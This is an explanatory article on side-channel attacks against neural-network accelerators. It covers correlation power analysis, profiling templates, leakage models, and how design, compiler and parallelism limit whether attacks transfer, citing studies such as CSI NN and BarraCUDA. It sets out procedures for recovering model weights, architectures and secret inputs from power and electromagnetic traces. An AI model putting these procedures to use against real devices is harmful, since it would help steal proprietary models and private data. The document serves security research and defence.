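# Why side-channel attacks on neural-network accelerators often fail to transfer across devices

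## What is a side-channel attack on a neural-network accelerator?

A side-channel attack infers a secret from a physical by-product of computation, such as the time a chip takes, the power it draws or the electromagnetic field it emits. The attacker records these signals while the chip runs normally, often thousands of times, without interfering with its software, and uses statistics to relate the recordings to the values the chip processes. Researchers first published such attacks in the 1990s, against smart cards that held cryptographic keys. Since about 2018, they have applied the same techniques to neural networks, where the secret is a trained model or its input data.

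An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that runs neural networks quickly. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units, and neural-network engines built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Many attacks on accelerators have succeeded, but most were carried out on a single chip with one set of software. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, called the existing attacks "highly platform dependent".

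### Layers, weights and partial sums

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which goes on to the next layer. In the simplest case a layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values are the inputs, the w values are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the inputs. A convolutional layer, common in networks that process images, slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) over the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Nearly all the computation in both types of layer is multiplication and addition.

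A network's architecture is the types, sizes and order of its layers, and its weights are the numbers it learns in training. An attacker who has both can run a copy of the network, but one who has only the architecture still has to train it, which takes data, computing time and expertise.

A chip does not add up a long sum in one step. It keeps a running total, the partial sum, which starts at zero:

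z(i+1) = w(i)·x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

When weights 5 and 2 are multiplied by inputs 3 and 4 and the products are added one at a time, the partial sums are 15 and then 23. At each step, an attacker who knows the inputs and the partial sum so far has only the next weight left to find. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this in *BarraCUDA* to recover weights from Nvidia GPUs. Nine 16-bit weights have about 10⁴³ possible settings, far too many to try, but finding the weights one at a time takes at most 9 × 65,536 guesses, or about 590,000.

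Chips differ in how many of these steps they perform at once. A microcontroller, the small processor in a thermostat or a fitness band, executes instructions more or less one after another, so each multiplication appears at a separate time in a recording. A GPU starts hundreds of small programs, called threads, and runs them in groups of 32. On the boards in the BarraCUDA experiments, each of the GPU's multiprocessors could issue instructions to four such groups in every clock cycle, and the timing of a given group varied from run to run. A measurement therefore mixes the activity of many threads, and the value an attacker wants appears at varying times. Newer GPUs also contain Tensor Cores, specialised units for multiplying matrices, which do even more work at once. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores by predicting the energy use of a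 whole group of threads, since threads in a group tend to share weights or inputs.

On an FPGA, the engineer designs the circuit, so two FPGAs of the same type can run the same network in quite different ways. One common layout is the systolic array, a grid of small processing elements that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack that extracted weights from an FPGA with this layout. Tensor processing units also use a large systolic array, but theirs is fixed in silicon.

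How a network runs on an accelerator depends as much on software as on hardware. TensorRT, the Nvidia software used in the BarraCUDA experiments, times several ways of computing a layer and keeps the fastest. Below, "design" therefore means the hardware together with the compiler and libraries used to run the network on it.

### Why a chip's power use depends on its data

Digital circuits store and move bits by charging and discharging tiny capacitances through transistors. Flipping a bit draws a small current, which also produces an electromagnetic field, while a bit that doesn't change draws very little. The number of bits that flip depends on the data being processed. For example, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) note in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that more transistors may switch when a processor adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00.

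A trace is a recording of a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emission during a computation. A single trace reveals little about any one bit, because the rest of the chip's activity also affects the reading. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces of a smart card as it encrypted random data. They sorted the traces by one bit of an intermediate value and compared the readings at the moment the card computed that value. The readings averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 within each group. The two groups overlap so heavily that they can be distinguished only by averaging many traces.

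Welch's t-test expresses how convincing such a difference is:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the mean of each group, s its standard deviation and n the number of traces in it. With the smart-card figures and about 2,000 traces per group, t comes to about −15.5, far beyond anything chance would produce. With ten traces per group it would be about −1.1, which chance produces easily. Side-channel researchers use the test for leakage detection. In BarraCUDA, for example, Horvath and colleagues compared traces in which a weight stayed fixed with traces in which it took random values, on a device they controlled, to find where and when the weight affected the signal. A large t shows that the signal depends on the weight, though not that an attack can work the weight out.

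To go from dependence to recovery, the attacker needs a leakage model, a formula that predicts the signal from the values the chip handles. Two are in wide use. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it: 5 is 0101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other: going from 5 (0101) to 6 (0110) changes two bits. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, put the relation in one line:

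W = a·HD(D, R) + b

W is the measured power, D is the new value, R is the previous value, a is the contribution of one flipped bit, and b is everything else, including noise. If the chip clears its wires to zero before each transfer, R is zero and the formula reduces to the Hamming weight of D. If the chip overwrites an old partial sum with a new one, the Hamming distance between z(i) and z(i+1) is the natural choice. The right formula therefore depends on circuit details that are not visible in the trace.

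### Simple power analysis and correlation power analysis

In simple power analysis, the attacker inspects one or a few power traces for visible patterns, such as a repeated burst for each neuron or a pause between layers. This works for coarse features such as the number of layers, but rarely for weights.

Correlation power analysis (CPA) handles the fine detail. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts the signal for each known input, and measures how well the prediction follows the real readings. The yardstick is the Pearson correlation:

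r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²)

where h is the prediction for each trace, t the reading, and a bar marks an average. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The attacker repeats this for every candidate and keeps the one with the highest r.

Suppose a chip computes a first partial sum z(1) = w·x. The attacker knows the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and wants to find the weight, which is 5. The chip draws 50 units plus 10 for each bit of the result that is 1, with some noise, and the four readings are 71, 89, 82 and 78.

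| Candidate weight | Products | Predicted number of 1 bits | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 11, 33, 55, 77 | 3, 2, 5, 4 | −0.24 |

For candidate 5, the readings average 80 and deviate from that average by −9, 9, 2 and −2. The predictions average 3 and deviate by −1, 1, 0 and 0. The products of the paired deviations add up to 18. The squared deviations add up to 170 for the readings and 2 for the predictions, so the correlation is 18 / √(170 × 2), or about 0.98. The attacker picks 5, computes z(1) for every trace, and moves on to the second weight. A wrong pick would make the predictions for later weights unreliable.

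Candidate 10 is missing from the table because it would have tied with 5. Doubling a whole number in binary only appends a 0, so the number of 1 bits stays the same for all four inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) calls such a tie a collision. A negative input breaks this tie because, in the usual eight-bit code for signed numbers, −5 contains seven 1 bits and −10 contains six. If the attacker adds the input −1 and reads 120 units, the correlation is 0.997 for candidate 5 and 0.987 for candidate 10. The correct candidate, 5, now has the higher correlation, but on a noisy chip the attacker needs many traces to confirm such a small difference.

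Noise also shrinks the correlation for the correct guess. For a word of m random bits, Brier and colleagues derive a correlation of a√m / √(ma² + 4σ²), where a is the contribution of one bit and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is ten times a, the correlation for the correct guess of an eight-bit word is only about 0.14. Every thread or circuit that runs at the same time but that the prediction leaves out adds to σ, which is why parallel hardware is harder to attack than a microcontroller.

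The Pearson correlation used in CPA does not change if all the readings shift by a constant or are multiplied by the same positive factor. The attacker in the example therefore did not need to know about the 50 units or the 10. They still had to know that the chip computes w·x, which number format it uses, and when the computation happens.

### Profiling and templates

Other attacks first learn the signal from examples. In profiling, the attacker runs known computations on a copy of the target that they fully control and records the signal each one leaks. Each stored example is called a template. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, define the requirement strictly as an exact copy of the system and full knowledge of how the network runs on it. During the attack itself, the attacker compares new traces with the templates and takes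 the closest match. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a recent profiled attack on floating-point weights.

On the invented chip above, the templates would be about 70 units for two 1 bits, 80 for three and 90 for four, so a single reading of 82 is enough to suggest three. If a second copy of the chip always drew ten units more, three 1 bits would produce about 90 units there, and the attacker would read them as four unless they noticed the shift and corrected for it. This constant shift would not affect CPA on the second copy.

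Many attacks combine the two ideas. BarraCUDA uses a profiling device with identical hardware to learn which partial sums the GPU computes and when they leak, then runs a correlation attack on the target.

### CSI NN, the starting point

Most later work builds on an attack that Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) ran on microcontrollers rather than accelerators. In *CSI NN*, they measured the electromagnetic emissions of an 8-bit Atmel chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 while the chips ran networks on known random inputs.

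They recovered a network piece by piece. In a small network they could count the neurons in the trace by eye. They identified activation functions by how long they took. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU averaged about 6 microseconds and softmax about 814. Sigmoid and tanh both averaged around 185 to 190 microseconds, but tanh was sometimes much faster, which distinguished the two. For the weights they used CPA with the Hamming-weight model, because the chip clears its data bus before each transfer. They assumed the weights lay between −5 and 5 and tried values in steps of 0.01, using 1,000 traces. In one test the attack returned 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89. An error that small is acceptable because a network still works with nearly correct weights, whereas a cryptographic key has to be exact.

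To find where one layer ended and the next began, the researchers attacked each neuron twice, once assuming that it took its inputs from the same source as the neurons before it and once assuming that it took those neurons' outputs. The wrong assumption gave a lower correlation.

On the ARM chip, the recovered networks were almost as accurate as the originals. A network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, which classified handwritten digits, was 98.16% accurate, and its recovered copy was 98.15% accurate, with an average weight error of about 0.0025. Accuracy fell from 60.9% to 60.87% for a smaller network with four hidden layers, and from 78.47% to 78.11% for a convolutional network that classified small colour images. The convolutional network stored its numbers as 8-bit integers, and recovering it required between 10,000 and 50,000 traces, depending on which intermediate value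 the attack targeted.

These figures seem to conflict with a more recent account by Qaiss and colleagues, who write that earlier CPA attacks worked only on toy examples or, at most, on the first two layers of larger networks. The digit network has nearly 280,000 weights in five layers of connections, so the attack on it, as reported, is an exception. But Batina and colleagues give accuracy and average error for the whole network, not error rates for each layer, and their chip had none of an accelerator's parallelism. Their result is good evidence about small networks on simple processors.

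### What attackers want and who can reach the chip

CSI NN targeted both the architecture and the weights. An attacker may want only the architecture, either because it is a trade secret or because knowing it helps recover the weights. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a $3 induction sensor to recover detailed information about a network's layers from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

The remaining target is the input, which could be a medical image or a private message. In the 2018 preprint of *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues reversed their method, using known weights to recover a secret input from one trace. This is possible because the first layer multiplies the same input by many different weights in turn. They cut the trace into one piece per multiplication and treated the pieces as separate traces. About 20 multiplications were enough for a reliable result.

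All of these attacks require a way to measure the chip. This is easy at the edge, meaning in cameras, cars, drones and other devices outside a data centre, because the owner can open the device. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model. In a data centre, only the operator and its staff have physical access, so an ordinary customer has to work through software. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks of that kind, in which one customer of a shared machine observes timing, memory behaviour or power through hardware shared with the victim. Qaiss and colleagues caution that power readings from a chip's own performance counters may be too coarse to recover weights. Measurement may also be possible without touching the device. In *Kraken*, Horvath and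 colleagues detected emissions from a desktop GPU 100 cm away through glass, although they present that part as exploratory.

### What "transfer" means

An attack transfers if it also succeeds somewhere other than where its inventors developed it. That leaves open what has changed, and there are four possibilities:

- Transfer across units is success on another copy of the same chip. No two copies draw exactly the same power.
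- Transfer across setups is success with another board or another probe position. The chip computes the same values, but the path from the chip to the recording differs.
- Transfer across models is success on another network on the same chip. A layer of a different size may lead the software to compute its sums in a different way.
- Transfer across designs is success on different hardware, or on the same hardware with a different compiler or library. The number format, the order of the partial sums and the right leakage model can all change.

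The term "transfer" also does not specify how much work the attacker may redo. In method transfer, the attacker repeats the procedure on the new target with new preparation, which can include studying the design, finding the leakage and building templates. In trained-attack transfer, the finished attack works on the new target unchanged.

CSI NN is an example of method transfer across designs. Batina and colleagues developed their procedure on the 8-bit chip and repeated it on the ARM chip, where the weaker signal meant taking about twice as many measurements, which added less than a minute. They also wrote that the method "can be directly adapted" to FPGAs and GPUs, but reported no measurements on either. Later attacks showed that the principle works on GPUs, since BarraCUDA and *Kraken* both recover weights by correlating predicted partial sums with electromagnetic traces. But both teams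 first had to work out how the GPU's software arranges those sums, and *Kraken* also needed a new leakage model for Tensor Cores. An attacker who relies on method transfer has to repeat that preparation for each new design, whereas a trained attack that transferred would need it only once.

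## What must an attacker know about the chip before measuring it?

Before using correlation power analysis (CPA), an attacker has to understand the chip well enough to predict its side-channel signal. For a neural network, the attacker must know which intermediate values the chip stores, in what order it adds up the products, what number format it uses, and what else it computes at the same time. The network's architecture doesn't determine any of these, so two chips can run the same layer and return the same result but differ on all four.

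Suppose a neuron has the weights 5 and 2. The chip writes the first product, 5·x₁, into a register (a small store for one number) and then overwrites it with the full sum, 5·x₁ + 2·x₂. Each bit that flips draws one unit of power, and there is no noise. The table gives the number of flips at the second write for four pairs of inputs. The last two columns give the predictions of two attackers who try the correct weights but misunderstand the chip. One believes the chip adds 2·x₂ first, and the other believes it clears the register before each write.

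| Inputs x₁ and x₂ | Register before and after | Actual flips | Prediction if 2·x₂ came first | Prediction if the chip cleared the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 15, then 23 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 5, then 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 15, then 17 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 and 7 | 25, then 39 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

An attacker with a correct description of the chip predicts the flips exactly, so the correlation is 1. For both mistaken attackers, the correlation is 0, so they would discard the correct weights. More traces would not help them, because there is no noise to average out. These four inputs are an extreme case. With other inputs, an incorrect description may still give some correlation, but a wrong pair of weights may then score higher than the right one.

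The number format changes the prediction too. Stored as a whole number, the sum 23 has four 1 bits (10111). In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, which splits a number into a sign, an exponent and a fraction, it has six.

### How many weights enter each stored sum

If a chip stores its running total after every product, the attacker can test the 256 candidates for each 8-bit weight separately, so recovering four weights takes 1,024 guesses. If the chip instead adds four products in one step and stores only the result, no stored value depends on a single weight. The attacker then has to guess all four together, from 256⁴ = 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. With eight products there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, which Brosch, Probst and colleagues, in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, treat as the most an attacker could manage.

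An attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of the four to zero. This cancels three products, so the stored sum again depends on one weight with 256 candidates. Four rounds of measurement, one per weight, bring the total back to 1,024 guesses. According to Brosch and colleagues, Gongye and colleagues recovered weights from a highly parallel accelerator this way, and their attack worked only when all inputs but one were zero.

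The trick requires the attacker to control the exact numbers that reach the multipliers, which is plausible in the first layer but not in later ones, whose inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. If the register starts at zero, it now goes from zero to w·x, so a weight and its double tie again unless the attacker can also use negative inputs.

An attacker may have to guess two weights together even if the chip stores every partial sum. Brosch and colleagues built a single multiply-and-add unit on an FPGA and recorded 100,000 power traces of it. The first product should have been the easiest target, but the unit loaded its next input in the same clock cycle. That activity dominated the signal, so the correct weight did not get the highest correlation. They then targeted the moment when the second partial sum replaces the first. This change depends on two weights, so they tested all 65,536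 pairs. About 20,000 traces were enough to identify the correct pair, but the margin was thin. Its correlation was about 0.79, compared with about 0.77 for the best wrong pair. In their noise-free simulation, the figures were 1 and about 0.2.

### What published attacks assume

In their 2024 review, Horváth and colleagues sorted these requirements into a taxonomy. They treat three assumptions as common to all the attacks: the attacker can get close to a device that has no countermeasures, can record and analyse power or electromagnetic traces, and has a profiling device identical to the target.

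What else the attacker must know depends on the goal. An attacker who wants the architecture may need to know the inputs. One who wants the weights needs the exact inputs and the architecture to calculate the partial sums, and some attacks also require knowledge of the hardware design. To recover a secret input with CPA, the attacker needs the architecture and the weights. Methods that recover only the outline of an image can work without the weights.

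The review lists 27 attacks and what the attacker must know for each. The table below counts them by platform. An attack with two goals appears under both.

| Platform | Attacks on the architecture | of which need known inputs | Attacks on the weights | of which take the architecture as given | of which take the hardware design as given | Attacks on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU or microcontroller | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
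| GPU | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FPGA | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

All 11 attacks on weights require known inputs, and seven of them also start from a known architecture. Eight of the 11 were on FPGAs, but they involved very different problems. Three of those eight targeted binary networks, in which each weight is a single bit, so the attacker has only two candidates to tell apart.

The review lists the hardware design as something the attacker must know for only two attacks, both by Yoshida and colleagues. Yet Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, write that most attack models assume a known hardware architecture. In the other attacks, the attacker probably gets this knowledge from the profiling device. For example, the review has no hardware-design entry for BarraCUDA, but the attack's inventors used an identical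 device to learn which partial sums the GPU computes. An identical device can therefore supply much of the required knowledge about the hardware, but to do so it must match the target's software as well as its silicon.

### The square-kernel assumption

Attacks that try to recover a network's architecture also assume that it follows common design choices. Every such attack in the review assumes that the kernels of a convolutional layer are square. Most also assume that the kernels' sides are odd numbers between 1 and 11 and that the kernel moves one or two positions at a time. These assumptions leave fewer architectures to search, and they hold for common networks. But some networks use non-square kernels, so Horváth and colleagues tested what would happen if an attacker encountered one.

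They ran single layers on a commercial accelerator on a Xilinx FPGA board and recorded its electromagnetic emissions. If a kernel of height h and width w moves one position at a time over an input of height H and width W, the layer has to perform

M = h·w·(H − h + 1)·(W − w + 1)

multiplications. The first comparison was between a 1×4 and a 2×2 kernel on an input of 224×224. The formula gives 198,016 multiplications for the first and 198,916 for the second, a difference of less than half a percent. The two traces looked nearly the same, apart from a slight difference in timing. An attacker who considers only square kernels would probably label both as 2×2, and any later attempt to recover the weights would then start from the wrong sums.

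The second comparison was harder because, on a 28×28 input, a 3×4 and a 4×3 kernel each visit 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications. The traces still differed visibly, so the signal must depend on more than the number of operations, presumably on how this accelerator fetches and arranges its data.

An attacker can avoid assuming that kernels are square only by first recording examples of other shapes on the same design. The evidence is limited to averaged traces of two pairs of kernels on one board. Horváth and colleagues compared these traces by eye and did not report how often a classifier would tell them apart.

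### Microcontrollers

An attacker needs to know the least about microcontrollers, because they execute one instruction at a time and a published instruction set describes what each instruction does. Much of what researchers know also comes from studying microcontrollers. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024), in *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, found that 64% of the published work on attacks and defences in this area concerns hardware that computes serially, while parallel accelerators dominate the market.

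An attacker who knows the chip can still be wrong about how it carries out the computation. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered a floating-point weight from an ARM Cortex-M4 that has a dedicated floating-point circuit, but their compiler setting bypassed that circuit. A software routine did the multiplication in a series of integer steps, and the leakage they measured came from that routine and the steps that follow it. If they had compiled the same network to use the circuit, their templates would probably not have fitted, even on the same chip.

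The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the architecture, chooses the input and knows where in the computation the target multiplication takes place. The chip also signalled the start of each run. They built the templates from 50,000 traces with known weights, then loaded the target network onto the same board. The attack recovered all 32 bits of one first-layer weight, 1.43. It succeeded in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in all trials with 263 or more.

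The number format affected both how the attackers searched for a weight and which wrong candidates looked most plausible. Fillo and colleagues first compared only the leading bits of the product, then added the rest once they had narrowed the range. This cut the number of candidates from 2³² to about 64,000. The strongest wrong candidates were a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the true weight. Halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so the products of these candidates have the same fraction bits as the correct product. An attacker who assumed 8-bit integers would have expected different errors.

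### Systolic arrays

To attack a systolic array, the attacker has to know which number each processing element holds in each clock cycle. In *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021) explicitly assumed that the attacker can feed in any data, knows the model's architecture but not its weights, and knows the accelerator well enough to calculate the contents of its registers. They considered this realistic where a product uses an open-source or standard design.

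They built two arrays of 3×3 elements on the same type of FPGA. Both multiply the same matrices and give the same results, but they accumulate in different ways:

- In the wavefront array, each element keeps its own running total. Inputs and weights flow past, and after three clock cycles the element holds a finished sum.
- In the second array, modelled on Google's tensor processing unit, each weight stays in one element and the running total moves on to the next element after every addition.

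The leakage model depends on which value each new partial sum overwrites. In the wavefront array, a new partial sum overwrites the previous one from the same calculation. In the TPU-style array, it overwrites one from a different row of the input. Both cases call for the Hamming distance, but between different pairs of numbers, so an attacker who confused the two designs would compute the wrong distances throughout.

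With plain CPA, the attack gave the correct weights for seven of the nine elements in the wavefront array and for five of nine calculations in the TPU-style array. The errors followed a pattern, as in one element where the attack returned 11, 23 and 36 instead of 22, 46 and 73. The first product goes into an empty register, which makes a weight hard to distinguish from half its value. Noise led the attack to choose 11 over 22, and that mistake carried over into the next two weights.

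The ties mostly disappear from the second product on, because the register already holds a number. Yoshida and colleagues used this to correct the first guess. Testing all combinations of three weights would take 2⁸ × 2⁸ × 2⁸ guesses, about 16.8 million. They instead kept the few best candidates for the first weight, continued the calculation from each one, and chose the chain with the highest correlation at the end. With four candidates, this takes 2,304 guesses. The method recovered the correct weights from all nine elements of the wavefront array and from seven of the nine calculations in the TPU-style array. Three of the nine weights in the TPU-style array remained ambiguous between two sets of values.

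The attack took 20,000 traces on the wavefront array and 50,000 on the TPU-style array. Yoshida and colleagues tested the procedure only on arrays of nine elements, but they expect it to work on other and larger systolic arrays if those arrays store accumulated sums in registers and the attacker can calculate how the registers change. The method would then transfer, but the attacker would need to know each design in advance.

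### How much parallelism is too much?

Brosch and colleagues measured how many parallel units it takes to defeat correlation power analysis (CPA). In their simple design, every unit receives the same input in the same clock cycle and multiplies it by its own weight. This is a natural way to compute a fully connected layer, with one unit per neuron. Weights and inputs had 8 bits, and each unit kept its running total in a 32-bit register.

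The researchers first simulated a chip with no noise, 10,000 times for each number of units, and predicted the activity of one unit at a time. As they added units, the correlation for the correct weight fell roughly exponentially and then levelled off. When they targeted the first product, wrong guesses had higher correlations than the correct one once there were about ten units. For later partial sums, the limit was about 15 units.

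The attack did worse on the real FPGA, where it failed with eight or more units, given 100,000 traces for each configuration. It also failed with eight units on a much easier task, in which the attacker already knows the first seven weights of a unit and needs only the eighth.

This seems to conflict with the successful attack by Yoshida and colleagues on a systolic array of nine elements. The two experiments used different boards and measuring equipment, so they are not a controlled comparison, but Brosch and colleagues offer an explanation. The elements of the systolic array handle different inputs at any one moment, so activity from the elements not under attack looks like random noise, which averaging over more traces removes. When all units share one input, their activity rises and falls together, so a wrong guess for one unit can match the real activity of its neighbours, and averaging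 over more traces does not remove that match.

To predict whether an attack will work, the attacker needs to know both how many parallel units the chip has and how it distributes its data.

The limits of 8 and 15 units apply when an attacker measures the whole chip and predicts one unit at a time. Brosch and colleagues expect that a small probe could still succeed if it picked up only a few units at a time, four or fewer on their FPGA. An attacker can also get around the limit by predicting several units together, as Horvath and colleagues did in *Kraken* for a group of GPU threads, but only for a design whose grouping they already understood.

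### Dataflow accelerators

Attacks that recover a network's architecture depend just as much on the chip's design. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) studies accelerators whose processing elements pass data directly to each other, which saves trips to memory. The attacker counts how many weights and inputs travel between the memory and the processing elements, rather than recording power. These counts are exact, so any difference in them between chips comes from the designs and not from noise.

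Take a layer with K kernels, each R×R in size and with C channels (the number of stacked grids in its input). A "weight-stationary" accelerator loads each weight once and keeps it in place until it has finished with it. The number of weight reads is then

weight reads = R² × C × K

The second convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, has 614,400 weights. The attacker knows from the previous layer that the number of input channels, C, is 96, so the kernel area times the number of kernels, R² × K, must be 6,400. Weerasena and Mishra list nine combinations that fit, from 1,600 kernels of 2×2 to a single kernel of 80×80.

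An attacker who knows the chip's design can narrow down the possible kernel sizes and counts. The accelerator in this example has four rows of 12 elements, and ten elements in each row were active. Because the design places only complete kernel rows side by side, the kernel's sides can't be 4 or 8, as neither number divides ten. Further checks on the kernel's step size and the padding around the image leave only the correct answer, 256 kernels of 5×5.

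In an "output-stationary" accelerator, each element instead holds one output until it is complete, and the chip rereads the weights for every new block of outputs. On one such design with 40 elements, the same AlexNet layer needs 21 blocks and 12,902,400 weight reads. An attacker who applied the weight-stationary formula to this count would conclude that the layer has 5,376 kernels of size 5×5 instead of 256.

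Weerasena and Mishra therefore wrote a separate algorithm for each type. To use either one, an attacker must know the number of elements, the capacity of the connections between them and the rules that assign work to them. With this information, the algorithms found the correct architecture of four neural networks on all six simulated accelerators. Weerasena and Mishra repeated the test on an FPGA for two of the weight-stationary designs, using counters they had built into the circuit. The results are strong evidence that an attacker who knows the chip's design can recover the network's architecture, but they are not evidence that an attacker could do so without knowing the design.

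### Compilers and libraries

On a GPU, software determines much of what an FPGA designer builds into the circuit. It usually turns a convolution into a multiplication of two large matrices and divides the work among thousands of threads. The software library determines how the matrices are split and the order of the partial sums.

The compiler can also remove the patterns that attackers use to infer a network's architecture. Without optimisation, a GPU might compute a convolution, write the result to memory, read it back and apply the activation function. The trace would then show two operations with a gap between them. A compiler can fuse the two into one program that applies the activation function straight away, which removes the intermediate write and the visible boundary without changing the layer's result.

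Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, report that earlier attacks based on machine learning fail on networks that have gone through this kind of fusion in TVM, a widely used open-source compiler. The attacks had learned to recognize separate operations, which the compiler no longer produced, so they can fail even when the chip and the network are the same.

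Their own attack works in two stages. The first model learns which operations TVM tends to fuse, within a layer and between neighbouring layers, and uses this to estimate which operations a GPU trace contains. The second learns how operations follow each other over time and reconstructs the sequence of layers. The attack outperformed the earlier methods on optimised networks. Fusion therefore does not permanently protect an architecture, but it forces the attacker to learn how the compiler fuses operations. The models would probably need retraining for a compiler that fuses them differently.

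Defenders can use the same dependence. *NNReArch* (2022) traces the electromagnetic leakage of VTA, an open-source accelerator, to features of the low-level code that runs on it. It proposes a defence that changes how the compiler schedules the network's operations, without modifying the chip.

Optimisation affects attacks on weights too. Mohammadi and colleagues list compiler optimisation, mixed precision (different number formats within one network) and hardware scheduling among the reasons traces of neural networks are hard to predict. Each can change one of the four facts that CPA depends on, so a software update could break an attack even if the device's hardware and model stay the same.

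### Measuring the design itself

An attacker who lacks some of these facts may be able to recover them from traces before attacking the weights. Lomet and colleagues tried this on accelerators generated by FINN, a design tool for FPGAs. FINN gives each layer its own circuit, so all layers run at the same time on different inputs. The user chooses how many elements work in parallel and how many bits each number has, and an attacker needs both settings to predict partial sums.

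In one experiment, researchers built eight versions of an accelerator for a small digit-recognition network, each combining one of four degrees of parallelism with either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. They recorded 800 traces of each version through sensors on the same FPGA. A classifier trained on most of these traces recovered the settings of the rest with more than 95% accuracy from a single trace, and was almost always right when it averaged four. It did not need to know the network's inputs, and it worked despite realistic noise from the processor next to the accelerator, which ran Linux throughout.

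Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number format, so this removes an obstacle. But the classifier only had to choose among eight versions it had been trained on. The attacker still had to know that the accelerator came from FINN, which configurations were possible and which network it was running.

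## How is a commercial accelerator reverse-engineered, and how long does it take?

Vendors rarely publish the order in which their chips and libraries perform a network's computations, so an attacker who wants the weights usually has to reverse-engineer the design first. Researchers have done this by reading the compiled code that runs on a GPU, by using side channels to map an encrypted circuit, and by comparing traces from an unknown circuit with traces from known ones. The published machine times range from under half a second to about twelve days, plus several minutes for each weight. These times cover different parts of the work, and none includes the researchers' time.

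### BarraCUDA: reading the compiled code

Horvath and colleagues attacked two small Nvidia computers for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They assumed that the attacker already knows the network's architecture and wants its weights. They had no access to the source code of TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks, so they did not know how it splits each layer into partial sums. But they could convert the compiled instructions that the GPU runs into assembly code, a readable list of the individual operations.

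All the convolution programs had the same three parts. The first sets up 64 registers for the running totals, the second loads inputs and weights and adds their products to those totals, and the third adds the bias and applies ReLU. The programs differed in how they added the products:

- With 16-bit floating-point numbers, one instruction performs two multiplications and adds the products to two separate totals. The program combines the two totals only at the end.
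- With 8-bit integers, one instruction performs four multiplications, adds up the four products and then adds the result to a single total.

Suppose the weights are 5, 2, 1 and 3 and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that the products are 5, 4, 3 and 12. In the 16-bit version, one total goes from 5 to 8, the other goes from 4 to 16, and the program then adds them to get 24. In the 8-bit version, the total goes from 0 to 24 in one step. An attacker who expected the products to be added to a single total one at a time would predict totals of 5, 9, 12 and 24, but totals of 9 and 12 never occur in either version.

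Reading the code once for each chip may not be enough, because TensorRT can compute a layer differently depending on the layer's number of channels, the number format, and the GPU's memory size and number of multiprocessors. Horvath and colleagues therefore write that an attacker has to work out how the target device computes each layer of the target network. The programs for different layers share a structure, so later layers probably take less work than the first, but a new network on the same GPU can still require new analysis.

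An attacker could also skip this analysis and test every plausible intermediate value until one correlates with the traces. Horvath and colleagues considered that feasible but slow, and did not try it.

### Finding where and when the sums leak

The assembly code shows the order of the partial sums but not when each one appears in a trace. The researchers could see the coarse structure by eye because TensorRT ran each layer as a separate program, and the signal dropped almost to zero between a program's three parts.

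To find individual weights, they ran the leakage test described earlier on their profiling device. The published example used 30,000 traces for the first weight of a layer and 37,000 for a bias. They repeated the test for every weight in the kernel and used the same kind of test to choose where on the board to measure.

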